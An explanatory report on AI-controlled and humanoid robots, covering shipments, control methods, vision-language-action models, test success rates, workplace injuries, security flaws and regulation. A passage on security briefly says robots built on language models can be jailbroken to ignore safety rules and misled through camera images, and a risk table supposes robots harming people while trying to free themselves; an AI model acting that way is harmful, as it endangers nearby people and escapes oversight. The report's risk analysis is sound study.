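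Unitree's sales make a narrower reading unlikely. Research and education accounted for 73.6% of its revenue. If they also accounted for 73.6% of the 5,900 robots that Smart Analytics Global credits to Unitree, those robots alone would make up 23% of world shipments. More than 90% of all other humanoids would then have to be industrial or commercial, and many of those were performers and guides.

In Counterpoint's third-quarter results, most of the growth also came from outside factories, from robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places. These uses are commercial, and some are useful, such as fetching medicines in a pharmacy, but their growth is poor evidence that humanoids are taking over factory jobs.

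The number of humanoids in factories is nevertheless rising. Counterpoint reports that the shares for manufacturing and logistics both increased in the first half of 2026, and that AgiBot has installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. But 4,000 humanoids in six months is little more than 1% of the roughly 300,000 industrial robots that factories install in that time.

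### What carmakers are testing

Carmakers are among the most prominent early customers, but their orders are small. Bieller told Reuters that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". If twenty carmakers each had 50 humanoids, the total would be 1,000, fewer than AgiBot ships in a typical month.

The pilots mostly involve moving and checking parts. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours over eleven months, less than one full-time employee works in a year, and had loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into some 30,000 cars. The pilot showed that a humanoid could do a real job on a production line for months, though an ordinary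 robot arm might also be able to do that job.

Chan notes that factories already have robot arms for repetitive tasks and may not need many humanoids. A humanoid has to be worth its price where an arm is impractical, such as in jobs that change often or aisles with no room for a fence. The IFR still sees no strong business case for humanoids in industry, and also cites missing safety standards and high training and maintenance costs.

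### How to check a new shipment claim

Suppose a maker announces that it shipped 1,000 humanoids last quarter. Five questions help turn that number into an estimate of how much useful work the robots do. The answers here are invented.

1. **What does the total include?** The maker's list shows that 400 are classroom models shorter than 140 centimetres. The other 600 would fit the IFR's height limit.
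2. **Who received them?** The maker kept 100 for its own showrooms and laboratories, so outside customers received 500.
3. **What do they do?** Customers use 400 for research, data collection and shows. The remaining 100 move boxes in warehouses.
4. **For how many hours?** Each of the 100 runs for five hours a day between charging and repairs, which makes 500 robot-hours.
5. **How much human help do they need?** Operators and technicians spend 200 hours a day steering the robots, freeing them when they get stuck and correcting mistakes.

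The labour that the robots save each day is then:

Hours saved = robots at work × hours per robot × speed relative to a person − hours of human help

At the speed of a human worker, the robots save 100 × 5 × 1 − 200 = 300 hours, or about 37 eight-hour shifts. At half that speed, they save only 50 hours, or about six shifts. Makers usually publish the first number, 1,000, but rarely the last three the formula needs. If a maker gives only shipments, readers can draw conclusions about its manufacturing capacity and sales, but not about how much work the robots do.

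## How to tell how much of a robot's work AI does

Judging how much of a robot's work AI does requires knowing what selects the robot's movements, how often they succeed and who steps in when they fail. A factory arm can weld for twelve years without any AI, and a humanoid running a large AI model may still need a person's help for half its shift.

### Six ways to control a robot

| Type of control | What selects the movements | Example |
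|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | An engineer, in advance | An arm repeats the same welds on every car body |
| Fixed program with machine vision | An engineer, with a camera correcting the position | An arm finds a part on a belt and shifts its stored path to match |
| AI that routes a fleet | Central software sends each robot somewhere, and a simple controller drives it there | Carriers bring shelves to warehouse workers |
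| Learned control policy | A trained model, from sensor data | An arm picks up an object it has never handled |
| General language model as planner | The language model picks the next step, and another system moves the robot | A robot fetches a rag to clean up a spill |
| Teleoperation | A person at a distance | A surgeon steers instruments from a console |

Machine vision is easy to mistake for AI control. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes a gripper that his company Rethink Robotics sold in the 2010s, whose built-in camera guided the hand to its target. Newer systems often use a neural network to find the part, but if an engineer programmed the movement that follows, AI only locates the part.

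Fleet routing can make AI's role look larger than it is. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it also announced an AI model for directing its carrier robots. The model only manages traffic, even though one could say that AI helps to control a million machines.

Language models were first used in robots for planning. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used one to break a chore into steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill, and other software had to turn each step into movement. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that by October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could set the gripper's exact positions itself. The name of a robot's model is therefore not enough to tell whether the model plans the steps or controls the movement directly.

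How much control the AI has greatly affects the results. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a study for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, but in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it steered from camera images. Conventional control software succeeded in 30% of attempts at the harder test.

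### How many robots does AI control?

No standard statistic gives the share of each type of control in the installed fleet, but other counts do set some limits.

Google announced the first vision-language-action model, RT-2, in July 2023. The twelve-year sum for the end of 2025 includes 5.09 million robots, and factories installed about 3.4 million of them before 2023, so at least two-thirds of the stock is older than the first such model. Owners can add new software to an old arm, but they have little reason to if it already welds the same seam correctly every time. Most factory robots probably still run fixed programs, with or without a camera.

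Humanoids are too few to change this, even if a learned model controlled every one of them all day. Counterpoint's counts for 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about 54,000, or about 1% of the stock of factory robots. Scientific American reported that most humanoids were still learning with teleoperators or in simulators.

To measure AI's share of the work properly, researchers would need to sample robots and record what chose their movements in each working hour and for how many minutes a person took over. Without those records, "AI-powered" on a sales sheet may mean anything from a camera that finds boxes to a model that controls every joint.

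### How a vision-language-action model works

Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains RT-2 with a test in which a robot had to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. The robot worked in a cycle:

1. The model receives the instruction and an image from the robot's camera.
2. It outputs a row of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens.
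3. The arm moves a few inches towards that position.
4. The camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again. A task like this can take dozens of cycles.

The robot's training demonstrations did not include Taylor Swift, but the model recognised her because its developers had first trained it on images and text from the internet. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to demonstrate every object a robot may encounter.

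RT-2 was slow. Its largest version ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. Newer models usually compute a whole series of movements at once, called an action chunk:

(camera images, instruction, joint positions) at time *t* → actions for times *t*, *t* + 1, …, *t* + *H* − 1

Here *H* is the number of actions in the chunk. If the robot carries out 50 actions a second and *H* is 50, the model has to produce a new chunk only once a second. π0, a model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card. The simplest systems stop the robot between chunks while the model computes the next one. Better ones compute the next chunk while the robot is carrying out the current one, and fit the two together so that the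 arm doesn't jerk.

### How developers train one

Developers start with a model that already handles images and language, then train it to produce movements. The first robot data usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. The model learns to predict the command the person gave in each situation. RT-2 learned from about 130,000 such demonstrations and π0 from about 10,000 hours of them.

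Because this is expensive, developers add data from elsewhere. GR00T N1.7, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, also learned from 20,000 hours of first-person video. Qwen-VLA learned from 7.2 million simulated robot runs. A simulated robot can drop a cup repeatedly without breaking anything, but simulated cloth and friction never quite match real cloth and friction. Kadam and Parsa also report that data from other robots and places were important for the performance of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, and that web data mainly helped it with unfamiliar objects.

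The developers then adapt the model to a particular robot and task, sometimes with as few as 50 demonstrations. At this point the robot can only imitate, so it copies an operator's hesitations along with the useful movements.

Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve on the demonstrations it learned from. The robot tries the task itself, and a second model estimates how well each attempt is going. Suppose the second model estimates that a half-folded shirt will take another 40 seconds. If its estimate five seconds later is 25 seconds instead of 35, the last movements were ten seconds better than average, and training makes such movements more likely. Physical Intelligence used a method of this kind for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, combining the robot's own attempts with demonstrations and corrections by experts. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of these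 tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

### Why robot data are scarce

Language-model developers can cheaply collect text that people have already put online for their own reasons. Robot training data is harder to get because everyday tasks such as loading a dishwasher leave no record of the motor commands a robot would need. Someone has to buy a robot, pay an operator and record the task. Google used 13 robots over 17 months to collect demonstrations for RT-2, averaging about 20 per robot per day.

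Recordings of robot movements are also harder to reuse than text, which any language model can train on. A movement recorded on an arm with seven joints and a gripper doesn't directly fit a humanoid with fingers. Unlike a language model's mistakes in training, a robot's can break the part it is handling or the robot itself.

Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at the humanoid maker AgiBot, estimated in July 2026 that leading language models had at least 10,000 times as much training data as robots. He thought a robot might need 100 million hours of data to do common chores straight out of the box, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. The largest real-robot datasets for which Kadam and Parsa could give an exact size contain about 20,000 hours, so such a robot would need 5,000 times as much. Ten thousand operators each recording 2,000 hours a year would take five years to collect 100 million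 hours.

Yao's estimate assumes that robots must learn mostly from data of this kind. The recent results of general language models make that less certain.

### What robots succeeded at in tests

The tests below differ in their robots, tasks and definitions of success, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. *LM-X* (2026) trains three specialised models on the same demonstrations and compares them on seven tasks. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tests several models on a cheap robot arm. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports early trials of GPT-6 Astra in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Another Chinese outlet, 量子位, covers Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) sets ten household and industrial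 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

| Test | Trials per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *LM-X*, real robots | 20 | LM-X 73.5%, GR00T N1.7 50.7%, π0.5 36.4% |
| *SO-101*, real arm | 20 | Moving a pen 70–95%, sorting by colour 0–10% |
| 机器之心, robot arm | 20 | Block into bowl 95%, round puzzle piece into its slot 10% |
| 量子位, real two-armed robot | 30 | GPT-6 Astra 19.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra 41.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, simulated humanoid | 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 61%, Claude Fable 5.2 43% |

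A robot's success rate often depends more on the task than on the model. All the models on the cheap arm could move a pen, but none could reliably sort by colour. On the simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A company can therefore get almost any success rate it likes by choosing which task to demonstrate.

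Small numbers of trials add to the uncertainty. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. On the cheap arm, the model SmolVLA averaged 32.5% and an older method 33.75%, a difference of one success in 80 attempts.

The improvement on Ember-0 is too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in about 198 of 480 trials, compared with about 94 for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

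General models have also overtaken specialised ones in at least one ranking. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the first two places in an index of robot-control tests, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, which evaluates robot models. Playground writes that frontier capabilities now double every five weeks. This refers to the odds that the best model outscores π0 on the same test, not to the number of tasks robots complete. The best language model still finished only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one of the index's benchmarks.

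### Unfamiliar places

Homes and workshops differ from laboratories, so a useful robot has to work in rooms its developers never saw. The best-known example is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained partly on data from about 100 homes and then had clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 addresses a related problem by transferring skills between robots with different bodies, including two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid.

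The simulated humanoid test also changed the room, lighting and layout for every scored attempt. Each language model first had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore scored its 61% in new scenes, although it had practised the same kinds of task.

High scores on a fixed benchmark are weaker evidence. Kadam and Parsa review findings that some specialised models with nearly perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. Such a model may have learned where a cup is in the test rather than how to find one.

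Physical Intelligence also offers its models to other companies. According to its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), one customer's wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another company's robot smooths the edges of parts for robots like itself, after four days of work on the model. These are real uses, but the announcement gives no success rates or interventions per hour, so they don't show how reliably the robots work.

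### Speed and cost

GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which Williams calls far too slow for most robot tasks. 机器之心 reports that when someone used it to control a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, the robot walked for only five seconds.

In Playground's figures, the best language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges for each of the hardest tasks it completes. It succeeds once in ten tries, so one attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50, and most of the 30 minutes goes to failed attempts. If it succeeded nine times out of ten at the same speed, a completed task would take a little over three minutes and cost about $13. That is still far more than the $1 it costs to employ a person for three minutes at $20 an hour.

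Specialised models are much faster than general-purpose ones because they are small enough to run on or near the robot. Many systems combine the two. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), an evaluation on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups, tested a system in which π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra checked and corrected them before the robot moved. The combination worked substantially better than either model alone, but frequent checking was expensive.

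Researchers disagree about whether robots will still need specialised models. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objected that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on a robot. The robot would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. That small model seems hard to omit from any machine that could hurt someone if it froze.

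A robot's real speed is also easy to hide in a video. Physical Intelligence labels its wheel-loader clip as double speed, and viewers should look for such a label before comparing a robot's speed with a person's.

### How small errors add up

A robot that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose a chore has 50 steps, the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 99%, and one failure ruins the whole chore. Then:

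Chance of finishing = success rate per step ^ number of steps = 0.99 ^ 50 = 0.605

If a robot has a 99% chance of completing each step of a 50-step chore, and the steps are independent, it finishes the chore about 61% of the time. At 90% per step, it would finish about once in 200 attempts. To finish 99 chores out of 100, it would need a success rate of about 99.98% per step.

These figures change greatly if the robot can recover. Suppose it detects some of its failed steps and gets one more try at each of those, with the same chance of success as before:

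Success per step with recovery = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

Here *p* is the success rate of a single try and *d* is the share of failures that the robot detects and can still fix. If *p* is 99% and *d* is 90%, the success rate per step rises to 99.89%, and the robot finishes about 95% of its chores.

| Success per try | No recovery | Recovers from half of failures | Recovers from 90% of failures |
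|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6% | 38% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

*Chance of finishing a 50-step chore, with at most one retry per step.*

So better recovery can help as much as cutting the error rate tenfold. Retries also add little time, because a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps needs only about one retry every two chores.

The calculation treats every step as independent, so it overestimates how often a robot that only imitates will succeed. If the robot's hand ends up two centimetres from where the operator's hand was, the camera shows a scene that never occurred in the demonstrations. The next movement is more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further from what it was shown. Action chunks help because the model makes fewer separate decisions, but the robot can't react to anything that happens while it carries out a long chunk.

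*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) shows how much this setting can matter. In simulation with one robot, the model X-VLA never succeeded when it took a new look after every five actions, but it succeeded in 30.2% of attempts with ten actions between looks and 93.8% with thirty. With a different robot, the same type of model did best at ten. A published success rate therefore describes a model together with its settings, and another laboratory may get a very different rate.

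The best evidence on recovery from errors comes from the 12-benchmark evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra studied demonstrations and then attempted simulated tasks with either the normal limit on the number of steps or ten times as many. On the two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, the higher limit roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%. The model completed about three-quarters of the attempts that had been unfinished at the normal limit, often by detecting a failed action and trying something else.

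Real robots benefited less because they have to stay within safety and mechanical limits and often have to finish on time. The model was also poor at detecting whether it had succeeded, and it couldn't reliably recover from serious or irreversible failures. In the formula, *d* is low for a robot that drops eggs, even if its software is advanced.

### From success rates to human help

Someone has to deal with the failures that the robot can't correct. If each one needs a person, the amount of help follows from the robot's pace:

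Interventions per hour = tasks per hour × share of tasks that fail

Figure's humanoids at BMW loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. A robot working at that pace with a success rate of 90% would need help about seven times an hour. At 99% it would need help every 83 minutes, and at 99.99% every 139 hours. 董 reports that AgiBot claims a success rate of 99.99% on an electronics production line. One person could look after many such robots if that figure covers every part in normal production, but the robots could need help many times more often if it leaves out jams, restarts or parts that a worker had already straightened.

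Companies rarely publish how many times per hour a person has to intervene, although factory managers need that figure most. GPT-6.2 Astra's 41% success rate on Ember-0 is impressive for research, but at the BMW pace it would mean 42 interventions an hour, and an employer would do better to have the person who intervenes load the parts instead.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Some roboticists think that better software alone won't give robots skilful hands. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, made the best-known case for this in September 2025. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that preserves what people need to understand them. For example, a telephone transmits enough of a voice for a listener to understand it, and a photograph captures enough of a scene for a viewer to recognise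 it. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and Brooks calls teaching a machine dexterity without one "probably dumb".

Touch provides a lot of information. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

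Common training methods leave out most information about touch. Video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press. Teleoperators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so their demonstrations can't teach a skill that depends on touch. Brooks notes that these methods are good enough for handling towels and T-shirts, where a simple pinch works and an error of a centimetre or two doesn't matter. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a learned policy goes straight from sensor readings to the next action.

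Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, had called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells chips and software for robots, and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs.

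But a robot may not need to sense the world as a person does. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, draws a comparison with driverless cars. Their cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but lidar and radar, which measure distances with light and radio waves, make up for it. A robot hand might likewise combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared. Ajeya Cotra, a participant in the discussion and a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. Timothy Lee, the other participant, thinks today's robot hands are still far behind human ones.

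The match experiment supports Brooks less than it first seems to. The woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, so touch there made her faster and surer but wasn't necessary. But she could still sense forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which most robots can't do nearly as well.

Recent results support the reply for some tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt on a test that earlier models had failed, and the main change was in the software. Playground also found rapid progress on precision tasks between August and November 2026, after a year without any. However, Brooks had already allowed for T-shirts, and neither result shows a robot plugging in a stiff connector by feel or working all day at human speed.

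Engineers are also trying to collect the missing data. Brooks himself describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The person moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the force at its joints, while sensors record what the robot hand touches. Amazon's Vulcan already has force sensors.

Teleoperation is a simple way to test whether hardware or software is holding a robot back on a particular task. If a skilled operator can do the task with a given robot hand and ordinary cameras, the hardware is good enough and better software could in principle match the operator. If the operator keeps failing too, the robot probably needs a better hand or better sensors, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

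## How to assess the harm AI-controlled robots can do now

A robot that fumbles a part wastes a little time, but the same mistake next to a person can injure them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of AI-controlled robots into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Some of these harms have already occurred, while others are predictions.

| Risk | Documented | Still hypothetical |
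|---|---|---|
| Physical, by accident | Factory injuries, a child kicked at a show | A group of robots running people over while trying to free themselves |
| Physical, on purpose | Attack drones in war, staged tests with hacked robots | A criminal injuring someone through a hacked household robot |
| Informational | A robot dog that let outsiders watch its owners | A household robot spreading propaganda while it folds laundry |
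| Economic | Lower employment and wages in American areas exposed to factory robots | AI-controlled robots replacing all physical labour |
| Social | Emotional dependence on chatbots | The same dependence on humanoids, on a large scale |

The economic evidence comes from factory robots that mostly ran fixed programs, so it shows what automation can do to jobs but not what AI adds. Perlo and colleagues mostly extrapolate the social risks from software. They expect a human-like body to strengthen the attachment people already form to chatbots. To illustrate bias and unclear liability, they imagine a peacekeeping robot that discriminates by skin colour and a robot surgeon that removes a healthy organ.

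### What changes when AI replaces a fixed program

When a robot arm runs a fixed program, an engineer can check it before anyone goes near. The arm follows the same path every time, so the engineer can run it, see how far it reaches and fence off that space. A learned policy computes the robot's movements from camera images, and nobody can test every image the camera might capture in a kitchen or a shop. Developers therefore rely increasingly on statistical evidence that the robot behaved safely in a large number of trials.

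This takes a lot of testing. If dangerous movements happen at random *r* times an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below *r* needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

Hours of testing without a dangerous movement = ln 20 ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

To show that a robot makes fewer than one dangerous movement in 100,000 hours, the developer has to run it for 300,000 hours without seeing any. A hundred robots working around the clock would need 125 days to reach that total.

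Remote updates can quickly make those results obsolete. A maker can send new software to every robot it has sold, which is the fastest way to either repair or introduce a fault. If the update changes the model that controls the movements, the earlier hours no longer prove much, and few companies would wait another four months before each release.

Robots of the same type also share software faults. For example, a model that mistakes a crouching child for a box can make that mistake in every home where it runs, whereas a loose bolt affects only one robot arm.

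A robot that works from images carries cameras, and often microphones, wherever it goes. Perlo and colleagues point out that, unlike a security camera fixed on one spot, a mobile robot can follow people from room to room and record their habits. Its developer may use the recordings to train future models, even though a visitor to the house never agreed to this.

### Injuries so far

The largest set of robot injury claims comes from Ohio. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims in the state insurer's records. Most were for minor injuries, and in 85% of claims the worker missed no more than a week of work. Six cases of permanent total disability accounted for 49% of the $8.3 million in costs.

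Many of these accidents had little to do with how the robot was controlled. In 19% of claims the robot's power was off, and 21% involved overexertion or similar strain, for example from lifting robot parts. About 84% of the injured people worked in factories, including temporary workers whom the study lists under services.

The 76% of claims that the study links to arms for "collaborative applications" probably include some involving ordinary arms. The term normally refers to arms designed to work beside people without a fence, but the study's reviewers seem to have used it for assembly, welding and material handling in general, which ordinary arms also do. American guidelines for collaborative arms only appeared in 2012, more than halfway through the period.

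Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, although companies were adopting more robots. Suresh and colleagues attribute the decline partly to safety standards and partly to better technology, but their data can't show how much each contributed. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

National figures are low too. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, a page by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, gives 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 accidents in the federal severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022:

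| | Accidents | Injuries | Typical injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary robots | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile robots | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

That is about ten accidents a year. By comparison, employers filed 9,034 severe injury reports of all kinds in 2024, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). The reporting system covers only about half of American workers, and researchers probably miss some robot accidents even among those workers. NIOSH said in 2019 that injury records had no standard code for robots, according to Claims Journal (2019).

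People often get hurt when they enter a robot's space to fix something. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker went inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the safety door, and the arm then struck the worker. The fence gave no protection because the worker was inside it.

These figures don't separate AI-controlled robots from other robots. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. The decline in Ohio doesn't refute these reports, because the data end three years before the first vision-language-action model.

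Humanoid robots have begun to injure people outside factories. In 2026 a Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach, Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an article for The Asia Business Daily. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10-kilogram object. The boy was reportedly not seriously hurt. In March another G1 had injured a child at a festival in Shanxi when it swung its arm during a dance.

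*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was working "as intended". This is believable, because such shows use programmed routines and the boy had leaned into the path of a spinning kick. A fixed program hurt him, and a robot with enough AI to recognise a child and stop would have been safer. Better perception can therefore prevent some accidents, even though learned control makes others harder to predict.

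### Security flaws in robots on sale

An intruder can make a well-tested robot dangerous. Most of the flaws described here affect Unitree robots, but that may be because they are fairly cheap and easy for researchers to buy. Other companies' robots may be no safer.

The clearest privacy case is Unitree's Go1 robot dog, which came with an apparent backdoor that let anyone watch customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The backdoor shows that outsiders could watch, but not that anyone did.

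Several later flaws affected whole product lines:

- IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw shared by two robot dogs and two humanoids. An infected robot could infect others nearby without any human help.
- In December 2025, speakers at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, presented a flaw in online services that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.
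- The US government's vulnerability database lists a weakness in the protection of software updates in NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*. An outsider could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. The flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling in February 2026.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, examined the Unitree G1 for the security company Alias Robotics and found both sophisticated defences and critical flaws. Repairs can be slow or hard to confirm. When a researcher disclosed two more flaws in the EDU version of the G1 in August 2026, owners had no verified software release that fixed them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

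AI gives attackers another way to compromise a robot. Language models can be jailbroken, or made to ignore their safety rules, and researchers have shown that robots built on these models can be jailbroken too. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker might also mislead a vision-language-action model through the images from its camera.

Deliberate harm through a hacked civilian robot still seems confined to experiments. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a test in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. This shows the machine can carry out an attack once someone controls it. The likelihood of such an attack depends on how many robots work near people and who would want to misuse them.

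### How to estimate exposure

Past injuries say little about a robot that few people have met yet. An estimate can instead multiply five quantities:

Injuries per year = robots × hours near people per robot × dangerous movements per hour × chance of hitting someone × chance that a hit injures

Suppose 10,000 humanoids each work near people in shops and care homes for 2,000 hours a year and make one dangerous movement per 10,000 hours. Someone is in the way one time in ten, and one hit in five causes an injury. The expected number of injuries is 10,000 × 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 40 a year.

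The movement rate is the weakest of these assumptions. If it were one every 1,000 hours, the estimate would rise to 400. Makers could calculate the real rate from their robots' logs, but they rarely publish even how often people have to step in.

The chance that a hit injures someone depends heavily on speed, because the energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed. An arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at one metre per second and 8 joules at two. If a 35-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 206 joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of the arm at one metre per second. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a bolted-down arm safer, but it may make a walking robot collapse onto someone nearby.

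So far the example treats dangerous movements as independent. Suppose instead that once every five years a faulty update reaches all 10,000 robots, and each makes one dangerous movement before the maker stops the fleet. That injures 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 200 people in a day, which is also 40 a year on average.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per year | 40 | 40 |
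| Injuries in a typical year | about 28 to 52 | 0 |
| Injuries on the worst day | usually 2 | 200 |
| Dangerous movements in a one-year trial with 100 robots | about 20 | none, in four years out of five |

A successful trial is therefore good evidence about independent faults but poor evidence about shared ones. If the maker sends each update to 100 robots first and the fault shows up there, about two people are injured instead of 200. Staging updates this way doesn't stop an attack that spreads from robot to robot, or help when many robots meet the same unusual situation at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

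### What the rules require

Safety standards for industrial robots were developed for fixed arms doing known tasks. They work best when people stay outside a safety fence while the robot moves, and when stopping the robot makes it harmless. Humanoids in homes or shops meet neither condition.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | Voluntary, new edition in 2025 |
| American R15.06 and R15.08, for industrial and mobile robots | Voluntary |
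| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Six Chinese national standards for humanoids | Voluntary, approved in 2026 |
| Nine Chinese mandatory standards for humanoids | Proposed in December 2026 |

ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, covers problems such as unreliable sensors. Perlo and colleagues argue that even recent revisions of the international standards don't address highly autonomous robots that can reason. Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

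The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, according to *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and forbids them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This limit suits a robot that loads a machine, but it is unclear what a general household robot's defined task would be. The regulation also requires that people can correct the machine at all times. Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting it means steering it in real time or updating it later, and who would have to do so.

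The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and the untargeted collection of facial images. An amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The AI Act requires companies to keep records for at least six months, while the EU's Machinery Regulation requires them to keep data on safety-related decisions available for a year. A company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both laws, although Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory.

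Privacy law is harder to apply to robots. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) holds whoever controls the data responsible and gives people a right to human intervention in important automated decisions. Someone who passes a robot in the street may not know who controls its recordings, and may not have time to appeal to a human once the robot is moving.

The United States has no comparable law for AI-controlled robots in general, though federal rules require drones to broadcast their identity and location. Suresh and colleagues note that robot safety standards still focus on manufacturing, although robots are spreading into services. A proposed programme for driverless cars would require participating companies to disclose how they train and oversee their vehicles. Perlo and colleagues see the programme as a model for other robots but can't tell which agency would be in charge.

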